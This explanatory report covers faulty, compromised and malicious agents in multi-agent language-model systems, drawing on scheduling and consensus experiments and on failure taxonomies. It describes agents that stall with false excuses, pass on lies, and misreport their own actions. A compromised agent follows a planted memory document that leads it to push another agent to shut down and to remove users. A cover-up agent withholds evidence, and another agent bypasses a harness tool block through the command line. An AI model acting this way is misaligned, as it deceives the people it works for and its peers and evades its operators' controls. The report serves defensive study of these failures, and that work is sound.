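# Faulty, misconfigured and malicious agents in multi-agent systems: how they stall joint work or steer its outcome through communication

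## What does it mean for one agent in a group to be faulty?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a kind of AI that reads and writes text. Since the model can only produce text, developers add a harness, software that gives the model context, turns its output into actions such as sending an email or changing a calendar entry, and feeds the results back. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and plans again.

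An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Private individuals can now be principals. For example, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) compares two consumer agents that can access their users' emails, logins and calendar events.

Agents form a group as soon as one of them can affect what another does or knows, usually by sending it a message. Sometimes the whole group serves one principal, as when a programming tool splits a job among several worker agents. That principal can inspect every member, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. In other groups the agents have different principals, and nobody has that control over every member. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls this second kind of group an agentic society. Its members both cooperate and compete, because every principal wants the joint task done but would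 prefer it done in the way that suits them. Such groups are at an early stage. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected their agents to each other on purpose, though agents working for different employees could still encounter each other in a shared document, codebase or calendar.

### Arranging a meeting

Scheduling is also a simple test of a group with several principals. In one experiment by Chugh and colleagues, a Professor Alvarez's agent has to arrange a half-hour staff meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants, whose courses leave few slots in common. Each agent sees only its own principal's calendar and has to learn everything else from messages. In one run, Alvarez's agent announced a meeting on Tuesday at 11:00, and the agent of one assistant, John, reported a conflict. Alvarez's agent then collected alternatives and moved the meeting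 to 15:00 that day.

An agent with all the calendars could solve this alone, but no agent has them all. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger scheduling test on the same pattern, in which no participant can see the whole problem or has the authority to impose a time. A meeting counts as arranged only if every participant writes it into the same slot and earlier meetings stay consistent across everyone's calendars. An agent also has good reason not to share its principal's whole calendar, which may show a medical appointment or a job interview, so the others must take much of what it tells them on trust.

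### Fault and failure

Chugh and colleagues call an agent "faulty" if it is incompetent, temporarily unavailable, misconfigured, compromised or malicious. In a group scheduling a meeting, the term covers both an agent with the wrong time zone in its settings and one whose principal wants to sabotage the meeting. Grouping them makes sense from the other members' perspective, because those members see only messages, and both agents may appear to be unavailable at every proposed time. Under this definition, a faulty agent can still be honest, meaning that it pursues the shared task in good faith, as an incompetent agent may do.

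Engineers usually distinguish a fault in one part of a system, such as one agent in a group, from a failure of the whole. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system stops delivering the service it should, and a fault as the actual or presumed cause of the error behind the failure. A fault can lie dormant. Suppose Sarah, another assistant, has an agent that works from a calendar whose Fridays are out of date. If the group settles on Tuesday, nobody will notice. Even an active fault may spread no further than the next agent. In one run by Chugh and colleagues, a student's agent falsely told Alvarez's agent that one of the professor's other commitments had been cancelled. Alvarez's agent asked for verification and offered a different time.

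A group can also fail when none of its members is faulty. With seven honest and competent assistants, the agents booked the staff meeting in two of ten runs when every agent ran on GPT-5.4, and in none when Professor Alvarez's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Much of the failure came from the harness, which kept the conversation with each assistant separate, so the model could not use what Sarah had written while it was answering John. When the researchers put all of an agent's conversations into one session, the group in which Alvarez's agent ran on Opus booked the meeting in nine of ten runs.

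The definition does not settle whether the harness is part of the agent. If it is, a harness that keeps conversations apart could count as a misconfiguration, which would make Alvarez's agent faulty. Chugh and colleagues count the agent as competent, presumably because separate conversations were the default. Avižienis and colleagues refer to the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which implies that someone has to decide what the cause was. They also allow for failures in which every part met its specification but the specification was inadequate. If nobody has told the agents how many assistants must attend, a group can get stuck on that question without any member malfunctioning.

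Groups with no faulty agent also fail on simpler tasks. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no agent preferring any particular number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a saboteur ended in a valid agreement. For the larger of the two models, success fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that saboteurs might be present, even though none were. Both were small Qwen3 models, and stronger models probably do better. In the scheduling test of Zou and colleagues, the average share of meetings successfully scheduled ranged from 77% to 93%, depending on the model and the cost setting. A group that fails with a saboteur in it might have failed anyway, so researchers can attribute to the saboteur only the difference in results between that group and the same group without one.

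### Liveness and validity

To say that a group has failed, we need to know what it was supposed to do. Computer scientists have worked for decades on a version of this question called consensus, the problem of getting several machines to settle on one value when some of them may misbehave. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) gives three requirements. Every correct participant must eventually decide (termination), no two correct participants may decide differently (agreement), and the decision must be admissible (validity). Without validity, participants could meet the other two requirements by always deciding on a value fixed in advance. Alvarez's group, for example, could always book Monday at 9:00, regardless of who was free.

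Liveness is the property that the group eventually decides. The theory sets no deadline, but real tasks such as the staff meeting have one, so experimenters have to set a limit. Berdoz and colleagues stopped their groups after 50 rounds of messages; for the staff meeting, the limit was the end of the week in which the professor wanted it. A faulty agent attacks liveness by stalling. For example, an assistant's agent might reply promptly to every proposal with an apology and a new conflict, so that nothing is booked by Friday. It might also delay the group so that booking a time takes ten times as many messages as it should. A group has also failed to decide if each member has written down a different time, even if the conversation seems finished.

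Validity means that the outcome is acceptable by a rule fixed beforehand. For the staff meeting, the obvious rule is that the half-hour chosen must be free on every calendar. Steering undermines validity. Suppose Sarah's agent falsely tells Alvarez's agent that John's Wednesday seminar is cancelled this week, and Alvarez's agent books the meeting over it. The group has decided in good time and everyone has the same slot in the calendar, but the meeting conflicts with John's seminar.

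How much steering an experiment finds depends on its rule for an acceptable outcome. Berdoz and colleagues accept any number that some honest agent held at the start, provided all the honest agents end up on it. A faulty agent can therefore talk the group out of one honest proposal and into another without violating this rule. Chugh and colleagues use a stricter rule when they add faulty agents, requiring that an honest agent proposed the accepted time and that the faulty agent did not influence it. Suppose Tuesday and Wednesday both suit everybody, but the faulty agent invents a clash on Tuesday because its principal prefers Wednesday. If the group then chooses Wednesday, the outcome passes the first rule but fails the second. The second rule is closer to what principals care about, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to work out what the group would have chosen without the faulty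 agent's influence.

Protecting one property tends to leave the other more vulnerable. If Alvarez's agent books only when every assistant has consented, nobody can force the group into a slot that an assistant rejects, but any one assistant can stall the booking. If the agent may book without waiting for late replies, stalling is much less effective, but the professor may end up in a meeting without the one person who needed to be there.

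### The Byzantine agent

Researchers who want a guarantee often assume the worst about a faulty member, which is that it may behave in any way at all, including lying. Distributed computing calls such a participant Byzantine, a term from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper's story, divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals must agree on a common plan while communicating only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The story represents an engineering problem in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of a computer system.

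The loyal generals need to adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues admit that the second condition is hard to make precise because it requires defining a bad plan, so they don't try and instead let the generals vote. A small number of traitors can then change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and they reason that neither plan could be called bad in that case. This is reasonable for an army with one aim, but less reassuring for agents with different principals, who may care a great deal which of two acceptable options wins.

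The paper also assumes that the generals can tell when a message is missing, and it gives them a default order, retreat, so that a traitorous commander cannot block a decision by sending nothing. This default does not help with the assistant's agent, which always replies but reports another conflict each time.

The Byzantine assumption is appealing because it covers every kind of faulty agent at once. A group that can withstand a member capable of anything can also withstand one that is merely broken, so nobody has to diagnose which it is. But a group can tolerate only a limited number of such members. In experiments with language models, "Byzantine" often means something milder. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, for example, Byzantine agents had to send the same message to everyone and could not forge identities or suppress other agents' messages.

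### Messages in ordinary language

The classical theory also assumes that the loyal generals carry out their algorithm exactly. Language-model agents have no such algorithm for interpreting what they read, and they can all misinterpret it together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of several agents that must approve a change to a computer system. Each agent identifies itself correctly, replies in time and follows the voting rules. Yet a quorum, meaning enough agents to proceed, approves a change that gives an account write access to a live system it should only be able to inspect. Agents that share a model or a source of information are especially prone to this because they may make the same mistake.

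Ordinary language makes deliberate harm hard to spot too. A conventional program can reject a message that has the wrong format or a forged signature. A message saying that John's seminar is off this week has neither defect. It is polite, it comes from a real colleague's agent, and in some weeks it would be true. The agent that sends it need not be lying. Chugh and colleagues found that models refused direct requests to deceive, but a malicious principal could state the falsehood as a fact and the agent would pass it on. In another of their tests, several students' agents each asked Professor Alvarez's agent a normal question about a single weekday, and the answers together exposed the professor's schedule for the week.

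Restricting what agents can write removes some of this. In one of the older scheduling protocols that Zou and colleagues use for comparison, agents exchange little more than the status of each proposed slot, which leaves no room for threats or sad stories. An agent can still falsely report that it is "busy", and anyone who cannot open its calendar cannot distinguish that report from a true one.

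## What kinds of faulty agent are there, and can the others tell them apart?

Chugh and colleagues sort faulty agents by cause into five kinds: incompetent, temporarily unavailable, misconfigured, compromised and malicious. They do not define these terms, but most have a counterpart in Avižienis and colleagues' 2004 classification of computer system faults.

### Five causes

An incompetent agent cannot do its part of the task reliably, even though it is configured correctly and nobody means the group harm. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked in separate containers and could reach each other only by message. In one run, a lead agent wrote in a legal memorandum that it had not reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it. Another agent listed in its directory had the report,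 but the lead had contacted no one. Readers of the memorandum see only a statement that the report is missing. A more capable model might fix this, as might a harness that makes the lead ask its peers before it files. Every agent is wrong sometimes, so somebody has to decide what error rate is too high for the job. For human professionals, Avižienis and colleagues expect that decision to need a board of inquiry or a court.

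A temporarily unavailable agent would do its part if the others could reach it in time. Again, nobody intends harm, and its peers see silence or a late reply. In another run of the same legal task, a different lead did contact the agent that held the report. That agent was waiting for a third one, and by the time it had finished its assessment, the lead had filed the memorandum and the channel had closed. Retries, longer deadlines and a second source all help. Shekkizhar and colleagues blame the lead for filing too early, so a missed deadline does not show which agent was at fault.

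A misconfigured agent is capable enough but runs with the wrong settings, permissions or connections. In another of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tasks, a group had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup final, and only one member had internet access. That agent's harness blocked the built-in web-fetching tool but left the command line open. After two blocked attempts, the agent told the others, falsely but in good faith, that it could not look anything up, and the group failed. Only whoever runs the agent can correct the harness, not its peers. This example is debatable too, because a more resourceful agent would have got round the bad setting. In another run, an agent used the command line and correctly reported that Spain had won.

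A compromised agent follows instructions from an outsider who has no right to give them and who intends harm, usually without the principal's knowledge. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents a case on a chat server shared by several agents. A researcher playing the outsider persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the server and keep a link to it in its memory file. The outsider could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server after the outsider added a list of banned members to the document. Flux was dealing with the same Ash as before, under the same name. To repair an agent in this state, somebody has to remove the link, clean the memory and find out who else has received the document, which Ash had already sent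 to a third agent.

A malicious agent does harm because its principal wants it to. In one experiment by Chugh and colleagues, a student's agent asked a mutual acquaintance's agent to host a gathering and invite a particular person without mentioning the student, as a stalker might. When every agent ran on GPT-5.4, this worked in 10% of runs, and the target saw only an invitation from a friend. It often failed because the student's agent refused to send the request. Such refusals help, but a determined principal can rephrase the request or switch to another model. The other agents then have to exclude the malicious one, limit what it can do, or hold its principal to account afterwards.

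### Sorting by behaviour

Distributed computing classifies faults by what a participant does rather than why. A participant with a crash fault stops for good. One with an omission fault fails to send or receive some messages, and one with a timing fault sends them too early or too late. Byzantine faults include all three, along with any other behaviour.

Temporary unavailability fits this scheme fairly well because it shows up as missing or late messages. The other causes can produce any type of failure in the scheme. For example, an incompetent agent can miss a deadline, and a malicious one can pretend to be offline. The word "Byzantine" is also used inconsistently. Avižienis and colleagues reserve it for failures that different users perceive differently. If John's agent tells everyone the same falsehood about Tuesday, it is Byzantine in the broad sense but not in theirs.

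Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, offers a finer list for agents that delegate work to agents they did not build:

- crash: the agent does not respond
- timeout or omission: it is too slow, or drops the request
- refusal: it declines the task
- partial result: it returns incomplete or poor work and, ideally, says so
- confident but wrong result: it returns a fluent, well-formed, incorrect answer and signals no doubt
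- drift: its reliability changes while its advertised skills stay the same
- misrouting: the task reaches an agent whose skills do not match it

The calling agent notices a crash or a timeout on its own. It notices a partial result if the other agent reports it, and an honest refusal is useful because the caller can try another agent. Drift and misrouting don't fit well in a list of behaviours because they are explanations for behaviour. From outside, a drifted agent looks like one that gives wrong answers more often than it used to.

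### The confident wrong answer

In Mittal's main example, a planning agent asks another agent to summarise some indemnification clauses in a contract. The summary is quick and well organised, but it mixes up which party indemnifies which. The planner receives no error message or malformed reply, so it copies the mistake into the final document. Asking the other agent how sure it is would not help much, because language models judge their own competence poorly. A second opinion from a similar agent may not help either. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If three agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

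Mittal reports no new measurements, but experiments support the same conclusion. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between agents in almost 16,000 runs. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% when the disruption removed part of a message's content, presumably because the remainder still reads like a normal message.

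*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs from the original error to the first visible symptom, which came a median of five recorded steps later. Seventy-two of the runs ended in a wrong output and 23 in no answer. In 90% of one system's runs, the run contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents catch such errors in time. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked at successful runs as well and found none in which an agent fetched a document again or went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a peer's calculations.

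An agent can be just as wrong about its own actions. The agent Ash once reported that it had deleted a secret when the data was still recoverable. A peer would have had to inspect the email account to discover the error.

### What two newer taxonomies add

"Compromised" is one item in the list of five, but security researchers divide it much further. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, adds seven failure modes after a year in which the company's testers attacked deployed systems. Several are ways for an outsider to gain influence over an agent. In a supply chain compromise, for example, a third party's plug-in or tool description contains instructions in ordinary language that change what the agent does without changing any program code. In session context contamination, an attacker introduces, early in a long session, material that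 biases later steps without making any single step look abnormal.

Goal hijacking can compromise an agent only in part. The attacker's instructions look like part of the legitimate task and redirect the agent's goal without taking over the rest of the agent. John's agent, for example, could handle nine meetings properly and mishandle only the tenth. Another entry, inter-agent trust escalation, covers a possible next step, in which the compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it lacks and the coordinating agent does not check.

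These distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Operators can pin the versions of the tools an agent uses, record where each piece of its context came from, or require cryptographic proof of identity. None of the seven additions covers an agent that is merely offline or bad at its job.

In their October 2026 taxonomy of 20 failure modes, Shekkizhar and colleagues mostly studied agents that nobody was attacking. Some of the failures arise between agents rather than within one. For example, two parties to a contract may file records that disagree. If each recorded what it understood, calling one of them faulty would be arbitrary.

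They also judge every agent by its own principal's interests and by the rules of the joint procedure. In one simulated dispute over a service outage, the vendor's and the client's agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent scored four out of ten for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage. This gave the vendor, though not the client, reason to complain. The study shows that such failures occur but doesn't estimate how common they are.

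### One message from five faulty agents

Suppose the staff meeting is booked for Tuesday, and John's agent writes to Professor Alvarez's agent: "My principal can no longer make Tuesday." An agent without a fault would send this if John had to go to the dentist that day. Each of the five kinds of faulty agent could send it too.

| Sender | What lies behind the message | What would reveal it later |
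| --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | John has a dentist's appointment | The appointment is in his calendar, and he goes |
| Incompetent | The agent took a note about a colleague's leave to be about John | The calendar is correct and shows John as free |
| Temporarily unavailable | The clash was real, but John cleared it while his agent was offline | A correction arrives after the group has moved the meeting |
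| Misconfigured | The agent reads the calendar of a different John | The settings name the wrong account |
| Compromised | A shared document told the agent to decline every Tuesday | The instruction is in the agent's memory, and John did not write it |
| Malicious | John is free but wants the meeting to fail | John's messages to his agent, or his whereabouts on Tuesday |

The text is identical in all six rows, so Alvarez's agent cannot tell them apart by reading it more closely. Every fact in the right-hand column concerns something that has not happened yet or that the agent cannot observe.

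A message is evidence of malice only if malicious agents send it more often than other agents do. Suppose that one agent in a thousand is malicious, that a malicious agent always cancels, and that an agent with no fault cancels one meeting in ten. A single cancellation then raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 1%. Further cancellations raise it more, but they also raise the probability that the agent is reading the wrong calendar, because that fault may also make it cancel every time. Alvarez's agent can therefore learn from repeated cancellations that something is wrong with John's agent, but not what is wrong. A careful malicious agent can avoid suspicion altogether by cancelling no more often than other agents do and choosing the meetings that matter.

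Alvarez's agent could ask for a reason, but a malicious principal can prepare one. Checking elsewhere helps only if the second source is independent of the first. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's chat account. The agents messaged that account to check and accepted a reply claiming to be from Andy as proof. They were right that it was Andy, because the email was a test, but an impostor would have given the same answer.

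Chugh and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can distinguish strategic deception from honest communication, for example when only later events can verify a claim. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) define Byzantine agents to include both those that follow the protocol but make mistakes and those that break it, and they assume that the remaining agents cannot tell the two kinds apart. Sometimes the receiver cannot even tell whether the sender is at fault. When Zhou and colleagues disrupted the agents' underlying network, different disturbances could produce the same symptom, and one disturbance could produce different symptoms.

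This argument applies only to messages that an honest agent might also send. In one of Chugh and colleagues' experiments, a student's agent threatened to report the professor unless it got the slot it wanted, which reveals something about its intentions. In other runs it made softer appeals for accommodation, which could have come from any student in difficulty. Detectors that compare many messages have more evidence than a single reader, but they still need some difference in behaviour to detect.

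### Agents that fit more than one description

In the malicious case, John's agent need not know that he is free. If he tells it that he has a clash, it may pass this on, as agents did in the false-cancellation experiment. The agent is then honest and only John is malicious. His colleagues may as well treat the two as one party, since they receive the same message either way and need the same protection. The difference matters to the model's developer, because training the model never to lie would not have prevented the false message. Avižienis and colleagues would call John's input an external fault, meaning one that enters a system from its surroundings, which include its users.

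An agent can also look malicious because it is loyal. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated security incidents, an incident commander's agent was part of a cover-up. It withheld the log entry that would have settled the cause and asked the forensics agent to keep an innocent explanation open. The two agents then filed contradictory reports. The commander's agent sabotaged the joint investigation, but it did so in service of its principal. Withholding information is sometimes legitimate, as when a negotiator's agent keeps its principal's lowest acceptable price secret. Telling these cases apart requires a rule, set beforehand, about what agents may withhold. In a milder case, John's scheduling agent might report that Tuesday is impossible because John dislikes early meetings. Most colleagues would forgive one assistant for this, but if all seven assistants do it, there may be no slot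 left.

Agents also move from one kind to another. Ash was compromised once the outsider began adding rules, but it was arguably misconfigured before that, because it took instructions from a file that a stranger could edit. Avižienis and colleagues note that an outside attack usually needs such a weakness to exist already. Faulty agents can also recover. Lee and colleagues regard an agent that makes mistakes as only temporarily Byzantine, because exchanges with its peers may correct it.

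An agent can change after the others have judged it, so their judgement may no longer hold. Mittal notes that a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's description. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that Byzantine behaviour in these agents emerges gradually, and that the share of compromised agents can change as an infection spreads. It therefore seems safer to apply a label such as "faulty" or "malicious" to an incident than to an agent.

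### Cause or behaviour?

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults mainly by origin, using eight criteria that yield 31 likely combinations, and separately classify failures by what the system's user experiences. Using both classifications is probably the right approach for groups of agents too, because people need them at different times.

While the group is still trying to book its meeting, an agent's behaviour is a better guide to how to respond than the cause of that behaviour. If John's agent is silent, Alvarez's agent can try again or proceed without it. If John's agent makes a claim that conflicts with another source, Alvarez's agent can ask for proof. Alvarez's agent doesn't need to know the cause in either case. A defence can also target a behaviour without targeting its cause. Zhou and colleagues compared measures that keep the work running with measures that protect the evidence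 agents pass to each other, and found that the two kinds rescued different runs.

Afterwards the cause matters more. The same false clash may call for a better model, a corrected account setting, a cleaned memory or a serious conversation with John. The wrong remedy could be unfair as well as useless, for instance if the group excluded John because of a bad setting. Researchers who want to repair systems therefore try to trace failures to their origins. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes the AgentFail taxonomy, which sorts root causes by whether they lie in an agent, the workflow or the platform. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, argue that attempts to improve a system lack direction without a reliable diagnosis.

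However, diagnosing a fault requires access to the agents' logs and settings. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. Engineers can read every agent's logs and settings only in the first. In the other two, Alvarez would depend on what John chose to share, and John has no reason to share anything if he is the problem.

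Designers of a group of agents have to make assumptions about the cause of a fault even when nobody can establish it, because what happens next depends on the cause. An outage usually ends by itself. A weakness in one model can affect every agent that runs on it at once. If Alvarez's agent proposes Wednesday instead, an agent that reads the wrong calendar may well accept, whereas one whose principal wants the meeting to fail will report another clash.

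## How can one agent stop a group from finishing?

A faulty agent can stop a group from finishing by exploiting weaknesses that already delay honest groups. To separate the delays that occur in honest groups from those a faulty agent adds, Chugh and colleagues had agents arrange a professor's meetings, first with only honest members and then with one member that was trying to stall.

### How honest groups get stuck

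The agents had two tasks. In the first, one, three, five or seven students each wanted a private half-hour with the professor, whose calendar also had blocks of time for grant writing and revising papers. The second was the staff meeting, with the same numbers of teaching assistants. Every version of both tasks had several solutions. A run succeeded if all the agents agreed on the meeting times and kept every earlier commitment in their calendars. The researchers ran each setting ten times with all the agents on GPT-5.4, and ten times with one agent, typically the professor's, on Claude Opus 4.8.

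They also compared three ways of handling messages. In the first, agents wrote to each other one to one and the harness kept each conversation in a separate session. In the second, agents still wrote one to one, but each agent had a single session for all its conversations. In the third, used only for the staff meeting, a group chat delivered every message to everyone in the same order.

Private meetings became harder to arrange as the number of students grew. With separate sessions and GPT-5.4 throughout, all ten runs succeeded with three students, but only six did with five. The professor's agent typically gave out slots as requests came in and never revisited them. If it gave Monday to Mara, who was free all week, and Diego then asked for Monday, the only day he was free, it would turn him away instead of moving Mara. In some runs, a student's agent made room for the professor by deleting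 a meeting with the student's adviser.

When a professor's agent and one student's agent both ran on GPT-5.4, they booked a meeting in every run but sent an average of 162 messages per run. They kept exchanging thanks and acknowledgements after the booking, and often passed on their internal reasoning too, which prolonged the exchange. The average was 19 messages when the professor's agent ran on Opus. Nobody intended the extra messages, but an agent could probably cause them on purpose just by answering every message politely.

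The staff meeting failed in other ways. GPT-5.4 usually picked a free time on the professor's calendar and asked the assistants to confirm it. That worked if the first proposal suited everybody, which is less likely in a larger group. Opus usually asked everyone when they were free first. With separate sessions, it could not combine the answers, and it never succeeded with three or more assistants. Some of these runs ended in a split booking, where assistants held different times for the same meeting. Others ended in livelock, where agents keep sending messages but get no closer to a decision.

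A single session solved most of this for Opus, in both small and large groups. The assistants' agents could have written to each other but never did. In effect, the professor's agent collected everyone's constraints and solved the problem alone, which is only practical if the others trust that agent.

With five assistants, all running GPT-5.4, the group chat cut the average number of messages per run from 237 to 10. But Opus succeeded less often in the group chat than with one-to-one messages, especially in larger groups, because the agents talked over each other. A fixed order of delivery doesn't help if agents write their replies before they have read the latest message. Chugh and colleagues give an example with three agents. Alice's agent proposes Tuesday, Bob's accepts, and Cara's asks for Wednesday. Bob's agent then switches to Wednesday, and Alice's agent announces Wednesday because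 both of the others now seem to prefer it. Meanwhile, Cara's agent has dropped its request for Wednesday. The proposals keep changing because all three agents are trying to accommodate each other.

Honest agents can also block each other even when they exchange few messages. *DPBench* (2026) tests groups whose members need the same resources at the same time. Such groups can deadlock, meaning that each agent holds something another one needs and waits for the rest. John's agent might hold the seminar room and wait for the projector, while Sarah's holds the projector and waits for the room. When the agents could send one batch of messages just before committing themselves, they still deadlocked in 86.7% of runs, which was not measurably better than with no messages. Computer scientists have long known two simple ways to prevent this: every agent takes resources in the same fixed order, or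 one agent takes them in the reverse order from the rest. But somebody has to give the agents such a rule beforehand.

Pairs of agents seem to have less trouble finishing. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an assistant agent deals with one counterparty at a time over a meeting request or a sale. Frontier models completed most of the tasks, but often on worse terms than they could have got for their user.

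### The assistant who always has an excuse

To test stalling, Chugh and colleagues repeated the staff meeting but replaced one assistant's agent with a faulty one. The faulty agent always answered promptly but made excuses for why its principal could not come. They tested it with one-to-one messages in a single session and with the group chat. The table gives the number of meetings booked in ten runs, for groups of three and five assistants.

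| Messages | Professor's agent | 3 assistants, all honest | 3 assistants, one stalling | 5 assistants, all honest | 5 assistants, one stalling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One to one | GPT-5.4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| One to one | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Group chat | GPT-5.4 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Group chat | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

In total, the honest groups booked 62 of 80 meetings (about 78%), while the groups with a staller booked 24 of 80 (30%). The staller accounts for the difference of roughly 48 percentage points.

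The individual cells are much less certain than the totals. With ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 11% and 60%. A fall from eight bookings to five could easily be chance. The unchanged five in the first row doesn't show that the staller was harmless there, since five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 24% and 76%. A fall from nine to zero is unlikely to be chance. With seven assistants, one of them stalling, groups that ran entirely on GPT-5.4 booked no meetings in one-to-one chats and only one in the group chat.

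### Why a timeout does not catch it

Engineers commonly handle an unresponsive machine with a timeout. If no reply arrives within, say, an hour, the others carry on without it. This works well for an agent that has crashed or gone offline, but the stalling assistant's agent always replies in time, so the timeout never expires. Each excuse also looks like progress, because it tells Alvarez's agent something about when the meeting can't happen.

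A deadline for the whole decision would expire eventually, and the professor had set one by wanting the meeting that week. But a deadline helps only if the agents have instructions for what to do as it approaches, and Chugh and colleagues found two gaps in them. The task did not set a quorum, so Alvarez's agent had no rule for whether it could hold the meeting without one of the assistants. The task also did not specify who could authorise a postponement, so when an assistant's agent asked to move the meeting to the following week, Alvarez's agent had to decide for itself whether to refuse, agree or ask the professor.

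GPT-5.4 often booked a meeting with the assistants who were available, then cancelled it when the faulty agent objected. In one run, Alvarez's agent booked Wednesday at 10:00 and cancelled after the agent of an assistant called Mara asked to postpone. Opus often booked nothing and instead waited for the professor to decide whether to go ahead without the missing assistant.

Successful runs also left the question of postponement to the professor, but in one of them Alvarez's agent kept its Wednesday booking while it waited for an answer. The mistake was therefore leaving the calendar with no booking in the meantime, not asking the professor. If the booking is kept and the professor never replies, the meeting still takes place on Wednesday. A staller gains from the professor's silence only when there is no booking.

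Stalling was also easy in this task because the assistants' courses left few free slots in common. If the honest agents share only three free half-hours, the staller can rule them all out with three excuses, and three excuses in a week are not suspicious. If they share thirty, it needs thirty excuses, which might make even a trusting colleague suspicious.

It's debatable whether Alvarez's agent was wrong to wait. An assistant who really was busy all week would have sent much the same messages, and a professor might prefer a late meeting to one without that assistant. Chugh and colleagues count a run as a failure if it defers the meeting beyond the requested week. That is reasonable for a weekly staff meeting but less so for a thesis defence. The principal has to choose between postponing and meeting without someone, preferably before the agents start, and the researchers propose a contract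 between the agents that specifies the quorum and who may postpone.

### Agreeing on a number

In the staff meeting, a staller can hide behind real calendar conflicts. Berdoz and colleagues used a number game without such conflicts, in which the honest agents try to agree on one of their starting numbers. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposed number and a short justification, reads a summary of the previous round, and then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when at least two-thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

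Every agent can see every proposal, so a group of honest conventional programs could finish almost at once, for instance by always choosing the lowest number proposed. The language models had no such rule, and fewer than half of their runs without a saboteur ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The rate also fell as group size increased, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

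When the instructions mentioned possible saboteurs, the larger model succeeded less often and took about twice as long to agree. This suggests that suspicion by itself can stall a group. A faulty agent might create the same suspicion by spreading a rumour, but in these runs the warning came from the agents' own instructions, which a model may take more seriously than a message from a peer.

Using the larger model, the researchers then added one to four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents and ran each combination 25 times. The success rate fell sharply with even one saboteur. Most failures in this game were failures of liveness, in which the group timed out without agreeing. Groups rarely agreed on an invalid result.

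That finding depends partly on the saboteurs' instructions, which were to prevent the honest agents from holding the same number when the game stopped. A game that ran out of time counted as a win for the saboteurs, and the instructions recommended voting to continue in most cases. The experiment therefore shows that these saboteurs could stall the group, but it's weak evidence that they could not have steered it if asked.

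### What the votes can and cannot explain

Saboteurs count towards the total but can refuse to vote to stop, so the stopping rule might seem to explain the damage. The table shows the effect of this rule with eight honest agents and saboteurs who never vote to stop.

| Saboteurs | Agents in total | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who can hold out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
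| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four saboteurs, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. Suppose they have already agreed on a number, and each has a 90% chance of voting to stop, independently of the others. The chance of the game ending in that round would then be 96% with one saboteur, 81% with two and 43% with three or four.

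This arithmetic suggests that withheld votes were not the main problem. The group needs six honest votes with or without a single saboteur, yet one saboteur was enough to make success collapse. The group also has 50 rounds, and even if it has only a 43% chance of stopping in each round, it has a 94% chance of stopping within five. For a game to last 50 rounds, some honest agents must keep doubting that they have agreed or keep changing their numbers.

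The instructions may have encouraged those doubts. Honest agents read that all agents had to propose the same value to win, although the game required this only of the honest ones. An honest agent that saw eight matching numbers and one different number could not know whether the different one came from a saboteur or from another honest agent that still needed persuading, so voting to continue would have been sensible. Similarly, Alvarez's agent didn't know whether the meeting could go ahead over one assistant's objection.

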